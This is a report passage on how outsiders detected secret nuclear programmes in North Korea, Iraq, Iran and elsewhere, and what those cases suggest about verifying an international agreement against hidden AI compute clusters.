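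Even after Hecker's visit, analysts struggled to tell whether the Yongbyon plant was operating. A 38 North study reported vapour from its cooling units and growing stains on the roof beside them, which showed only that the air conditioning was on. Melting snow above the stations that feed uranium gas into the centrifuges was better evidence, because the stations need heating only during enrichment. Running at full capacity, the plant should have received or sent out 300 to 400 cylinders of gas after 2012, but the study found no sign of any transfer.

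### The dispute over Kangson

David Albright, of the Institute for Science and International Security, said publicly in May 2018 that North Korea might have a secret enrichment plant called Kangsong, but he did not know exactly where it was. The first information had come from a defector who said he had worked near the plant, though not at it. South Korea had passed the defector's account to allied governments by about 2016 and treated it as unconfirmed.

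In June, press reports revealed that US intelligence called the site Kangson. Jeffrey Lewis and his team at the Middlebury Institute realised that this was the colonial-era name of Chollima, a town just outside Pyongyang. They searched the area and ruled out all but one large building, and the Diplomat published their finding in July. A US government source confirmed to the magazine that they had found the right site. Another source said that the United States had noticed construction there in 2007 but had not suspected a nuclear purpose until 2010.

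The article stated that the building was an enrichment plant, but Lewis told the magazine that "we can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant". Most of the visible signs could support either view.

| Sign | Reading in favour of enrichment | Sceptical reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wall a kilometre long, with housing inside | A secret site whose staff live under guard | Normal for a military factory, and weaker security than Yongbyon's |
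| No snow on the roof in winter | Machines run inside all year | Other industrial work also gives off heat |
| Frequent trucks | Deliveries of uranium gas and removal of waste | Too many for a working centrifuge plant |
| Monument and mural | The country's leader had made an unpublicised visit | Common at North Korean factories and institutes |
| Tall building with two rows of windows | Room for two floors of centrifuges | A workshop for heavy machine tools |
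| No cooling units found | Equipment might be hidden or further away | Centrifuges need a steady temperature |

38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) found "little tangible evidence" that Kangson enriched uranium or had anything to do with weapons of mass destruction. Albright thought the site was a reasonable candidate for an enrichment plant but wanted people to keep an open mind. One government had told him that the building was not consistent with a centrifuge plant. He also had reason to be wary of defectors' reports, because a government had once named four other places to him where defectors said there was an enrichment plant.

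The IAEA was also cautious, saying in August 2018 that the size of the main building was "not inconsistent" with enrichment. Albright read this as a weak endorsement.

Two years later, 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) made the fullest sceptical case, arguing that Kangson was more likely a machine shop that made parts for centrifuges. Centrifuges stand on concrete pads weighing several hundred kilograms, so the building's upper floor would be an odd place for them. The site also seemed to lack air conditioning and maintenance workshops. A full-scale plant should have 40 to 60 movements of gas cylinders a year, but a United Nations panel had reported that states watching the site had seen none.

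The missing cylinders turned out to be poor evidence. A few months later, 38 North's own study of Yongbyon, which everyone agreed was an enrichment plant, found no cylinder transfers there either.

### What North Korea's photographs added

In February 2024 North Korea began building an annex on the south-western side of Kangson's main building, and by early April it had finished the outside. In September state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges but did not give the location. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Photos Likely Show Undeclared North Korea Uranium Enrichment Site, Analysts Say* reports that Lewis found a "strong match" between one of the rooms pictured and the new annex, which had an odd shape and an unusual set of columns and beams.

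The IAEA agreed in November, when Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the photographs were consistent with both the main building and the annex, and called Kangson an undeclared enrichment facility. US analysts had used the same approach at al-Kibar, but with pictures obtained secretly, whereas North Korea published its own.

This makes it very likely that Kangson was an enrichment plant in 2024. The photographs cannot show what was in the building in 2003, or in 2018 when the argument began. North Korea could have converted a workshop later, as it did at Yongbyon, although the size of the building and the purchases of 2002 and 2003 fit an early centrifuge plant well. If Kangson was built for enrichment, US intelligence took about nine years from the start of construction in 2001 to suspect its purpose. The public learned where it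 was after 17 years and saw strong evidence of what it contained after 23 years.

The photographs also led to lower estimates of the plant's size. From the floor area, Albright had calculated that one floor could hold 5,500 to 6,300 centrifuges, and some intelligence analysts believed there were as many as 12,000 on two floors. Using the photographs, Lewis and Lair put the number in the main hall at 3,936. Errors in these counts matter because governments use the counts to estimate arsenals. The Diplomat's sources said that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had relied on assumed output from Kangson and Yongbyon when it estimated in 2017 that North Korea had material for at least 60 weapons.

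Estimates of the uranium stockpile changed just as much. VERTIC, a London research group that studies verification, had calculated that North Korea could have made between 280 kilograms and 2.1 tonnes of HEU by the end of 2023. Open Nuclear Network's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* gives a revised range of 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025. The revision accounted for how closely North Korea had packed the centrifuges in its newer halls and dropped some of the earlier scenarios.

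### Yongbyon and Kangson by late 2026

Once analysts knew what Kangson was, they could look for buildings like it. North Korea started one at Yongbyon in mid-December 2024 and had largely finished the outside by early June 2025, according to Beyond Parallel (2026), a CSIS project. On 9 June 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's board that the new building's dimensions and features resembled Kangson's. The IAEA had singled out the building within six months of the start of work, whereas US intelligence took about nine years to suspect Kangson.

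Confirmation took another year and again came from North Korea. Kim toured the new plant on 3 June 2026, and the IAEA matched photographs of the visit with satellite images taken during construction. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) reports that they showed centrifuges on both floors, with room for up to 28 cascades. The upper floor had seemed an odd place for centrifuges. In 2025, Lewis and Lair had predicted 24 to 32 cascades from the width and length of the hall. Their total was about right, although they had wrongly allowed for only one storey.

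The IAEA also saw indications that the annex at Kangson had started operating in January 2026, almost two years after North Korea finished its exterior. VERTIC now estimates that Yongbyon and Kangson together can perform 90,900 SWU a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). That would yield about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, or fifteen lots of 25 kilograms. Lewis and Lair's figures, with 28 cascades in the new plant, add up to 68,200 SWU, so VERTIC's estimate is a third higher even though photographs of the machines are available.

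Grossi told the board on 18 November 2026 that North Korea had begun another extension to the original Yongbyon plant in mid-September and completed the outside by late October. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the country is also thought to have an enrichment plant at Kusong.

The owner of a hidden AI cluster would be unlikely to help in this way. North Korea gains from showing its centrifuges because it wants other states to believe in its arsenal and no longer accepts the IAEA's authority. A government secretly breaking an AI treaty would have good reason not to reveal its server halls.

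### Empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

Earlier, the United States had accused North Korea of hiding a nuclear plant that did not exist. In 1998 US intelligence worried about a large underground site at Kumchang-ri, where satellite images showed tunnelling. A reactor or reprocessing plant there would have broken the Agreed Framework, even as inspectors at Yongbyon kept confirming that the declared plants were frozen.

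The suspicion became public through leaks, which Quinones, in *North Korea's Underground Construction*, blamed on intelligence officials who wanted to influence US policy. He had been the State Department's North Korea desk officer and had travelled widely in the country, where he saw that the government put many kinds of facility underground. With so many tunnels in the country, another one was weak evidence of a nuclear plant, however large it was. Quinones urged Washington to demand an inspection before drawing conclusions.

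North Korea said at first that the site was for storing food, and asked for $300 million to let the Americans in. After months of talks, they reached an agreement on 16 March 1999. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999) reports that a team of 14 visited the site from 20 to 22 May and found an extensive complex of empty tunnels. The digging was almost complete, but nearly all the walls were still bare rock, according to the official findings summarised by the Federation of American Scientists. North Korea had had months to prepare for the visit, but it could hardly have removed a finished plant and left bare rock behind.

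The exact cost of the visit is unclear. The Arms Control Association reports that North Korea dropped its demand for cash and that the United States agreed to a pilot project to help it grow potatoes. Washington was also sending large quantities of food, which it insisted was purely humanitarian. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* describes the food as a substitute for the cash and puts it at 600,000 tons, worth about $300 million, the sum North Korea had first demanded. North Korea might have received some of this food anyway, so $300 million is an upper limit on how much of the aid was payment for access.

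The visit also embarrassed the United States, as North Korean state media reported with satisfaction that the Americans had found "nothing but an empty tunnel". When reporters asked the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, how he could be sure that the North Koreans had not fooled the visitors, he said he could not see how anyone could have pulled the wool over their eyes "when there wasn't any wool", as quoted by the Acronym Institute.

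Critics objected that North Korea could still turn the tunnels into a nuclear plant later. The United States had foreseen this and negotiated the right to return. A second team went in May 2000 and found the site unchanged, according to the U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). About a year later, North Korea began building Kangson, which looked far less suspicious than the mountain site. It stood in open farmland, about a kilometre from the main road between Pyongyang and the port of Nampo.

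The visits worked because the accusation was easy to check. A reactor is large, takes years to build and cannot run in an unfinished tunnel. But if inspectors expected an AI cluster and found an empty hall, they could confirm only that the cluster was not there that day. The owner might bring in chips the following week and finish a banned training run long before a second visit a year later.

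## Iraq: what defectors and inspectors revealed after satellites had missed it

At Tarmiya, on the Tigris 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, Iraq built a uranium-enrichment plant with its own 175-megawatt electrical substation. The buildings were visible to satellites, but US intelligence did not work out what they were for until mid-1991, months after American aircraft had bombed them. By then Iraq had been secretly working on enrichment for nine years. An engineer who fled the country and inspectors who arrived unannounced at an army base did the most to expose the programme.

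### An old method, rebuilt

Iraqi officials told inspectors that they had turned to secret enrichment after Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. Davis and Kay, who both served on the inspection teams, report in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that Iraq began exploring electromagnetic separation in 1982 at Tuwaitha, the nuclear centre that the IAEA was already inspecting. It also worked on centrifuges and other methods, but electromagnetic separation got the furthest.

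The machine that does this is called a calutron. It turns a uranium compound into electrically charged atoms, or ions, accelerates them through a voltage V and bends their path with a magnet. An ion of mass m and charge q follows a circle of radius

r = √(2mV/q) / B

where B is the strength of the magnetic field. U-235 ions are 1.3% lighter than U-238 ions, so their circle is about 0.6% smaller. If the radius is one metre, as in Iraq's larger models, the two beams are about 13 millimetres apart after half a turn, and a collector in the right place catches mostly U-235.

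One pass through a calutron enriches uranium far more than a diffusion stage does, but a calutron processes very little uranium. Iraq designed its ion sources to produce a beam of 150 milliamps. With natural uranium as feed, such a beam carries only about 0.23 grams of U-235 a day. Iraq planned to run the sources 55% of the time. At that rate, it would have needed about 300 of them to make 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year, even if the collectors caught every atom of U-235.

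The main hall at Tarmiya had room for 70 separators. Davis and Kay estimate that if the plant had performed as designed, it could have made 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Two buildings beside the hall held 132 one-megawatt transformers. The substation could supply more than a hundred times the 1.3 to 1.4 megawatts that an efficient diffusion plant would need to make 25 kilograms a year. That much power could have run well over 100,000 H100s.

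Iraq began installing separators in January 1990 and had eight working when the war started a year later. Iraq said that Tarmiya had produced about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4%.

### Why a plant this size escaped notice

The United States used calutrons to make its first uranium bomb, then switched to diffusion, which was more efficient. American analysts therefore discounted the possibility that Iraq would use calutrons, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991), and most experts expected centrifuges. David Kay, co-author of the 1992 article, recalled in a United Nations oral history that Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who led the Iraqi programme, told inspectors he had known nobody would look for such an outdated technology (Kay (2000), in *Interview with David Kay*).

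The analysts were also judging the method by its performance in the 1940s. Iraq added microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-controlled manufacturing, which reduced the machines' downtime. It also had enough electricity, because it had large hydroelectric stations that stood idle much of the time.

Iraq's purchases did not reveal the plant either. Export controls did not cover the materials, vacuum parts and electronics that calutrons need. Iraq ordered the iron for the magnets from European foundries in a rough shape that would not arouse suspicion, then machined it at home. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* puts these orders at over 5,600 tonnes of soft iron from six companies. Davis and Kay leave open whether purchases on that scale should have made intelligence agencies ask questions.

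Tarmiya had no air defences or rings of fences, much like al-Kibar, although inspectors later learned that the whole surrounding area was closed to outsiders. Its power came through an underground line. During the war, US intelligence thought the site might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Then an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance showed hundreds of people hurrying to remove equipment. This convinced the Americans that the site was important, so they destroyed it, along with a copy that Iraq was building at Ash Sharqat in the north. They never bombed a factory at Furat that was meant to make centrifuges, because they took it for a general industrial plant, as a Pentagon spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (1991).

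Prototype calutrons were also running at Tuwaitha, outside the part of the site that IAEA inspectors checked. That part was little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne (1992), *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*.

Tarmiya is a reason not to rely on power supply to reveal a hidden AI cluster. Its electrical equipment was conspicuous, but analysts failed to identify its purpose because they had already dismissed the enrichment method that required it. Analysts today would be less likely to overlook AI as a possible use of 175 megawatts, but they could still mistake an unlawful cluster for a lawful one.

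### The engineer, the buried discs and the convoy

The ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA inspect any site. Iraq at first denied having weapons-usable material. When the first inspectors reached Tuwaitha in May, they found that Iraqi workers had stripped the bombed buildings, wrecked some further and spread rubble to cover the traces. Iraq claimed that it had been making transformers at Tarmiya. The inspectors noted that the site's huge electrical load did not fit that claim, but they left without an explanation.

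While inspectors were in Iraq, an Iraqi electrical engineer fled and said he had worked on an enormous electromagnetic separation project. Veterans of the wartime American calutron programme then studied the inspectors' photographs of Tarmiya, and the layout began to make sense.

According to a widely repeated story, an earlier clue came from American laboratories, which found particles of calutron-enriched uranium on the clothing of hostages whom Iraq had held at Tuwaitha before the war. Davis and Kay do not mention this. Even if the laboratories had this result before the bombing, US intelligence still misjudged Tarmiya.

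Satellites supplied the next lead, with a good deal of luck. Kay recalls that photo interpreters had seen Iraqis burying large objects near Tuwaitha just before the inspectors arrived, and had assumed they were clearing up bomb damage. As the inspectors left, the Iraqis began digging the objects up. The interpreter who noticed this had happened to study a different bombed site during the war, and he remembered the same odd shapes there.

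A second team went to Iraq in June to find the objects. Washington would not let the inspectors show satellite photographs to the Iraqis, so the Iraqis could deny knowing what the inspectors were talking about. The IAEA also gave at least a day's notice of where it wanted to go. On 23 June, Iraq kept the team out of a military site where the equipment was. When Iraq let the team in three days later, the equipment was gone.

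Kay, who by then led the few inspectors still there, decided to stop giving notice. He told his Iraqi escorts only that the next day's trip would be "toward" the base they had tried before. On 28 June his driver made a sudden U-turn on the highway and pulled up at another base, near Fallujah, where US intelligence had traced the equipment. The commander refused to let the inspectors search but allowed some of them to climb a water tower. From there they saw about a hundred trucks leaving by a back exit. Photo interpreters had assured them there was no such exit, because it was an emergency exit too small to show up in the images.

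Other inspectors drove 30 kilometres around the base to catch the convoy and photograph it, while Iraqi security men fired shots. The trucks were carrying calutron magnets, which the Los Angeles Times (1992) describes as discs 12 feet across, weighing 40 tons each. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment programmes and nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported.

Satellites tracked the disc-shaped magnets very well from one hiding place to another, but nobody looking at the images had known what the discs were. The engineer's account helped explain them, and inspectors on the surprise visit took photographs that Iraq could not dismiss.

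Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a bomb. In September, a more recent defector told US intelligence which building and room in central Baghdad held the programme's records. The building was across the street from hotels that inspectors had been using for months. The inspectors found procurement and personnel files there, a day after finding reports on an implosion bomb at another building. Iraqi forces kept the inspectors in the car park for four days before agreeing that both sides could copy the papers.

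### How a swipe shows past enrichment

Iraq had removed or destroyed most of the equipment, but some dust remained. Inspectors wiped objects in a bombed facility with cotton towels and found uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. The IAEA traces its use of swipes to these inspections.

The method works because handling uranium releases tiny particles, and filters cannot stop all of them. The particles settle on ledges and machinery, and people carry them into other rooms on their clothes and shoes. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, notes that even thorough washing is unlikely to remove every particle.

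The IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) describes how inspectors take and test swipes. They use a kit that the agency has packed in a clean room, to ensure that any uranium they find came from the site. Wearing gloves, they wipe a surface with a 10-centimetre square of cotton. They take several swipes in the same place, so that more than one laboratory can test them, and seal each one in bags.

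At the laboratory, technicians first measure the gamma rays from the swipe without opening the bag. They can also use X-rays to estimate how much uranium it holds, so they know how to handle it safely. They then have two main ways to measure the uranium's enrichment. In bulk analysis, they dissolve the whole swipe and measure the average proportion of each isotope. In particle analysis, they measure single grains a few thousandths of a millimetre across.

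Bulk analysis measures the average enrichment of a sample, which can hide a small amount of highly enriched uranium. If a swipe picked up 999 grains of natural uranium and one grain of the same size enriched to 90%, bulk analysis would give about 0.81% U-235, close enough to the natural 0.72% to look unremarkable. Particle analysis would pick out the enriched grain.

Technicians measure the grains with secondary ion mass spectrometry. The instrument fires a beam of ions at the sample, which knocks charged atoms off its surface, and then sorts those atoms by mass. It produces one image showing where the U-235 came from and another for the U-238. Each bright spot is a particle, and comparing its brightness in the two images gives its enrichment. An automated run can cover several thousand particles. Analysts then check whether the results match what the state has declared.

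The most revealing uranium samples from Iraq contained so little U-235 that only electromagnetic or laser separation could have produced them. Commercial plants usually leave about 0.3% U-235 in their tails, but one sample from a calutron's collector had 0.06%.

The Office of Technology Assessment says the samples played a key part in disproving Iraq's cover stories, but they probably contributed less to the first confession than the convoy did. Inspectors collected 464 samples of dust, soil, building materials and other non-nuclear material on their first eight visits, only 83 of them before Iraq's declaration of 7 July. The samples were more useful afterwards, for checking what Iraq had declared.

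Swipe samples also produced some misleading results. A scientist from an American nuclear laboratory unknowingly carried particles from his workplace to several Iraqi sites, where inspectors collected them. One building's concrete contained almost enough natural uranium to be worth mining. Because of such results, the IAEA now mixes blank swipes with the real ones without telling the laboratories which are which.

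The method later worked in Iran even after a clean-up. In early 2003 Iran said that it had made centrifuge parts at a Tehran workshop belonging to Kalaye Electric, the front company for Natanz, but had never used uranium there. It refused to let the IAEA take samples at the workshop until August, and by then it had extensively renovated the building. The swipes still picked up particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas.

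The highly enriched particles were harder to interpret. Iran said they had arrived on imported second-hand centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later found that the evidence tended to support this for most of the particles. A swipe can prove that enriched uranium was on a surface, but the enrichment may have happened in another country.

### When to believe an insider

The engineer of 1991 was right, and so was Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who worked until 1985 at Dimona, Israel's nuclear centre in the Negev desert. Foreign governments had known about the reactor there since 1960. Israel had shown American visitors the reactor several times, but never the underground plant for extracting plutonium. Vanunu secretly photographed the plant and took the pictures to the Sunday Times in London, which had nuclear experts question him before publishing his story in October 1986. Analysts still dispute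 how much plutonium Israel was making, but his photographs left little doubt that the plant existed. Israeli agents kidnapped him before the article appeared, and he spent 18 years in prison.

Several Iraqis who spoke to Western governments and journalists before the 2003 war were much less reliable. Khidhir Hamza had held senior posts in the nuclear weapons programme before 1991, and left Iraq in 1994. In 2002 he told a US Senate committee that Iraq could have enough bomb-grade uranium for three weapons by 2005. Albright and O'Neill (1999), in *Iraq's Efforts to Acquire Information about Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Related Technologies*, had already found problems with a report he wrote and inconsistencies in his interviews.

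The best-known false account concerned biological weapons. An Iraqi in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making them, and Colin Powell used his account at the United Nations in February 2003. German intelligence had not let the Americans question him properly. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made the story up.

Some defectors' claims were almost impossible to check. According to a watchdog group cited in Newswise's *How Close Is Iraq to Getting the Bomb* (2002), high-ranking defectors had revealed two completed bomb designs that Iraq never handed over. Inspectors could search Iraq for years without disproving this, because a design can fit in a drawer or on a disk.

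They could check for working nuclear plants, though, and correctly found none. Inspections resumed in November 2002. The newspaper Dawn reported that preliminary tests on some of the first ten swipes found no suspect uranium or plutonium. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the IAEA then visited all the sites that it or governments had identified as significant and found no evidence of banned nuclear work, although it was still waiting for some laboratory results. US intelligence nevertheless believed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, largely because it misread purchases of aluminium tubes. After the invasion, Kay led the American search for the weapons. He resigned in January 2004 and told the Senate that "we were almost all wrong".

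An insider's rank and motive matter less than whether he has recently worked on what he describes and whether someone can check it. The engineer's account matched photographs of an actual building. Hamza was far more senior than Vanunu, but he was making predictions about a programme he had left eight years earlier. Honest and dishonest defectors alike may want asylum or the fall of a government, so motive does little to separate them. The exiles who publicised Natanz got the location right but the purpose wrong, which made them useful for leads but not as a final authority.

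### Who would talk about a secret AI cluster?

Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective for verifying an AI agreement, and could test many kinds of claim, including claims about chip production and how a company develops its models. Baker and colleagues are more guarded. They see whistleblowing as simple and nearly ready to use, but say its effectiveness is unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Interviews have a similar weakness, since they depend on whether people can lie without getting caught.

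In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests getting people to talk by offering anonymous reporting channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and large rewards. He models the rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Such payments might tempt someone at a company, but it is less clear that they would persuade an employee of a secret state project who expects prison if caught.

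Iraq's record suggests that a large workforce does not guarantee an early leak when the state is brutal and leaving is difficult. Davis and Kay estimated that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. The engineer who exposed the calutrons left nine years after work on them began, once Iraq had lost a war. At least two more officials with detailed knowledge had followed him by September 1991, according to the New York Times.

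AI researchers are generally easier to reach. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to advancing frontier AI. Many change employers, publish papers and know colleagues in other countries, so others might notice if several stopped publishing at once. But a government that recruited them for a secret project could take away their passports, as a nuclear programme would.

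A cluster could also be known to very few people. A few dozen might be enough to install and run a thousand H100s, and most of them would not need to know what the chips were computing. At Tarmiya, a Yugoslav firm put up all the buildings to Iraqi specifications, and its involvement did not reveal the plant's purpose to outsiders.

Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps all of it by the time an agreement takes effect. A project run that way would have even fewer human researchers who could defect or accidentally reveal something in an interview.

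### Arriving after the chips have gone

An insider's tip is of limited use unless inspectors can act on it. Scher proposes international search warrants for suspect buildings and computers, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted. The nearest precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. No state has used this power, so nobody knows how well it would work against a government determined to hide something.

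Speed would matter more than it did in Iraq. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so a thousand chips in such servers would weigh about 16 tonnes, less than half the weight of one of the magnets in the convoy. One or two lorries could take them away. Even the 24 hours' notice that nuclear inspectors generally give under the Additional Protocol might be enough time to empty the hall.

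If the chips had been removed, inspectors could not use swipe samples to find out what the chips had been used for, because computation leaves no residue like uranium dust. The transformers, chillers and racks might remain and show roughly how many chips the building could run. The electrical equipment at Tarmiya helped inspectors because it contradicted Iraq's claim that the site made transformers, but an empty server hall would be consistent with an owner's claim to be waiting for the first lawful customers.

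Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors count the chips at declared data centers and leave cameras to make sure that none disappear, but an undeclared data center would have no chip count or camera footage.

Documents might survive. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail. In Baghdad, the files were better evidence of the bomb design than the ruined buildings were. But Iraq had kept moving its papers to avoid discovery, and digital records are easier to move. DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion parameters, at about one byte each, would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

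## How often secret nuclear programmes were found, and how far the record can guide AI

Iraq's calutron programme stayed secret for nine years, while North Korea's newest centrifuge hall drew the IAEA's attention within six months. Because single cases can support such different conclusions about how well searches work, several researchers have counted successes and failures across many programmes. Their totals differ, partly because they counted different things.

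### Counting programmes and counting estimates

The political scientist Vipin Narang classified states by how they pursued the bomb, and Allison and Herzog (2025) summarise his main categories in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Hedgers develop civilian technology legally and put off deciding whether to make a weapon. Sprinters openly try to build one as fast as they can. Hiders work in secret and hope to surprise the world with a finished arsenal.

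In Narang's account, South Africa is the only state that pursued nuclear weapons in secret and succeeded, but discovery does not explain all the other failures. Libya could not run its centrifuge programme competently, and Iraq lost a war over Kuwait. States also decide whether to hide partly by how likely they think discovery is, so the ones that would have been easiest to catch may never have tried.

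Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counted how often verification systems missed violations. He cites a list of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria, South Korea and Yugoslavia. None acquired a weapon while still a member, though North Korea did after leaving. By Baker's account, ordinary safeguards failed to detect what six of the seven were doing. The exception was North Korea, where the first inspections showed that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted.

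More encouragingly, Baker knows of no major failure where a state had an Additional Protocol in force. But he knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret enrichment plant, reactor or reprocessing plant under one. The nearest case is Iran, where inspectors found traces of undeclared nuclear work at three sites.

A perfect record over so few attempts is weak evidence of a high detection rate. If a system catches each violation with probability p, it will catch n in a row with probability pⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence, a perfect record therefore rules out only detection rates below 0.05^(1/n), which is 5% after one attempt, 55% after five and 74% after ten. Baker himself calls the protocol nearly untested against secret weapons work.

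*Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, assessed the accuracy of US intelligence estimates for 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly because existing policy distorted the analysis. *Weapons grade*, a 2010 magazine article by Koch about Montgomery's work, reports that the United States overestimated nine of the 16 programmes, including those of Libya, Iran and North Korea.

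The North Korean case shows how quickly such a score can go out of date. Montgomery told Koch that American claims about a North Korean centrifuge programme looked dubious, but within months Hecker saw more than a thousand centrifuges at Yongbyon.

Alex Bollfrass reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Cold War archives. He compared how well American, British, West German and East German intelligence had tracked nuclear programmes. He reports in Good Authority, a political science website, that American and British estimates were right well over 90% of the time, while the German ones were wrong about half the time. He adds that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s.

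Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined close to 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions between 1957 and 1966. Nearly 80% of those he could test were correct. The assessments went from highly inaccurate in the late 1950s to highly accurate in the 1960s, which Miller attributes to analysts learning from their early failures.

Researchers scored different things, which could explain much of their disagreement. Montgomery and Mount gave each country one verdict, so a programme that analysts misjudged for years counts as one failure. Scoring every estimate separately can give easy questions too much weight. An agency that correctly reports "no bomb programme" 90 times and misjudges all ten secret programmes would be right 90% of the time, even though its estimates would not help find hidden plants.

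Analysts can also overestimate how many states will seek the bomb while underestimating how far one state has got. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, found that most forecasts since the start of the Cold War had expected nuclear weapons to spread faster than they did, and that independent experts were more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. But at the end of the Second World War, American agencies thought the first Soviet bomb was most likely to come in 1953, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.

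The patterns Bollfrass found may be more useful for AI than his percentages. Estimates were better where IAEA inspections were stricter. They were worse for large, complex programmes and for states that also produced nuclear energy, since there was more lawful activity to sort through. They were also worse for programmes that imported a lot, which surprised him because foreign purchases ought to leave a trail. A country with a large AI industry and imported chips would have two of the features that made nuclear estimates worse.

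### How long identification took

None of these studies measures how long outsiders took to identify a secret facility. The table gives those delays for the main cases in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea.

| Facility | Work began | Outsiders identified its purpose | Detection delay | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq: calutron programme | 1982 | Mid-1991 | About 9 years | Mid-1991 |
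| Iran: Natanz | Mid-2000 | Late 2001 to mid-2002 | 1 to 2 years | Site in August 2002, purpose in December 2002 |
| Syria: al-Kibar | April to August 2001 | Spring 2007 | Almost 6 years | Researchers in October 2007, US government in April 2008 |
| North Korea: Kangson | 2001 | 2010 (suspected) | About 9 years | 2018, with strong evidence in 2024 |
| Iran: Fordow | January 2006 to June 2007 | Early 2009 | 1.5 to 3 years | September 2009 |
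| North Korea: first Yongbyon centrifuge hall | April 2009 | November 2010, when North Korea showed it | 19 months | November 2010 |
| North Korea: new Yongbyon centrifuge hall | December 2024 | June 2025 (probable) | Under 6 months | June 2025, confirmed in June 2026 |

The Iraqi delay is measured from the start of work on the method, because Iraq developed it at Tuwaitha before building Tarmiya. The median delay is between 1.5 and 3 years, depending on the true dates for the two Iranian plants.

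Seven cases are too few for a reliable median, and they are not a fair sample because the table cannot include plants that nobody has found. If outsiders had missed one plant for every one they found, half of the 14 delays would not have ended yet, and the true median would be at least nine years.

The table also makes detection times for recent plants look too short. A plant begun in 2023 could be in the table only if someone found it within three years, whereas one begun in 2001 has had 25 years to be found. The short delay for the new hall at Yongbyon may reflect better methods, since analysts knew by then what Kangson looked like. But if North Korea started another hall in the same month and hid it better, the table would not include it.

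Sensors have changed too. The U-2 photographed only a narrow strip of ground in detail, whereas Allison and Herzog note that commercial satellites now take high-resolution pictures daily. The time it took to find a plant in the 1980s is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to find a similar building today. The people who hide plants have also learned to disguise them, as Syria did when it covered the outline of its reactor.

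The identification dates depend on what governments have chosen to reveal, and their silence makes searches look less successful than they were. The same table drawn up in 2017 would have left out Kangson, which the United States had suspected for seven years without saying so in public. Some governments may have identified other sites earlier than they admit, or may still be watching plants they have not disclosed.

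Baker gives two reasons to think that few finished weapons programmes remain secret. A state that wants deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has the bomb, and of the ten states that acquired one, only Israel and South Africa did not announce it promptly. New leaders may also reveal what their predecessors hid. Both reasons apply better to bombs than to individual plants. Syria's new government, for example, reported only in 2026 a fuel store holding uranium for a reactor that Israel had destroyed 19 years earlier.

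### South Africa: an announced plant and secret bombs

South Africa is difficult to score because it did not hide its enrichment plant. The government announced in 1970 that it had developed its own enrichment process and would build a pilot plant. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not have to let inspectors in. But it kept secret that the plant would supply uranium for weapons.

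In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, American images supported the finding, and South Africa called off its plans under pressure from both countries. After that, foreign governments had good reason to believe that South Africa was working on a bomb. Two years later an American satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean, and experts still disagree about whether it was a nuclear test and, if so, which country carried it out.

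By the end of the 1980s South Africa had six finished bombs. It took them apart before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and President F. W. de Klerk told the public about them in March 1993.

A researcher using the same correct dates could record South Africa as an early detection or a complete failure, depending on what the searchers were looking for. They did not need to find the enrichment plant, and they identified a weapons effort before the first bomb was ready. But they did not stop it, and the public learned that the bombs existed, and how many there had been, only when South Africa disclosed them.

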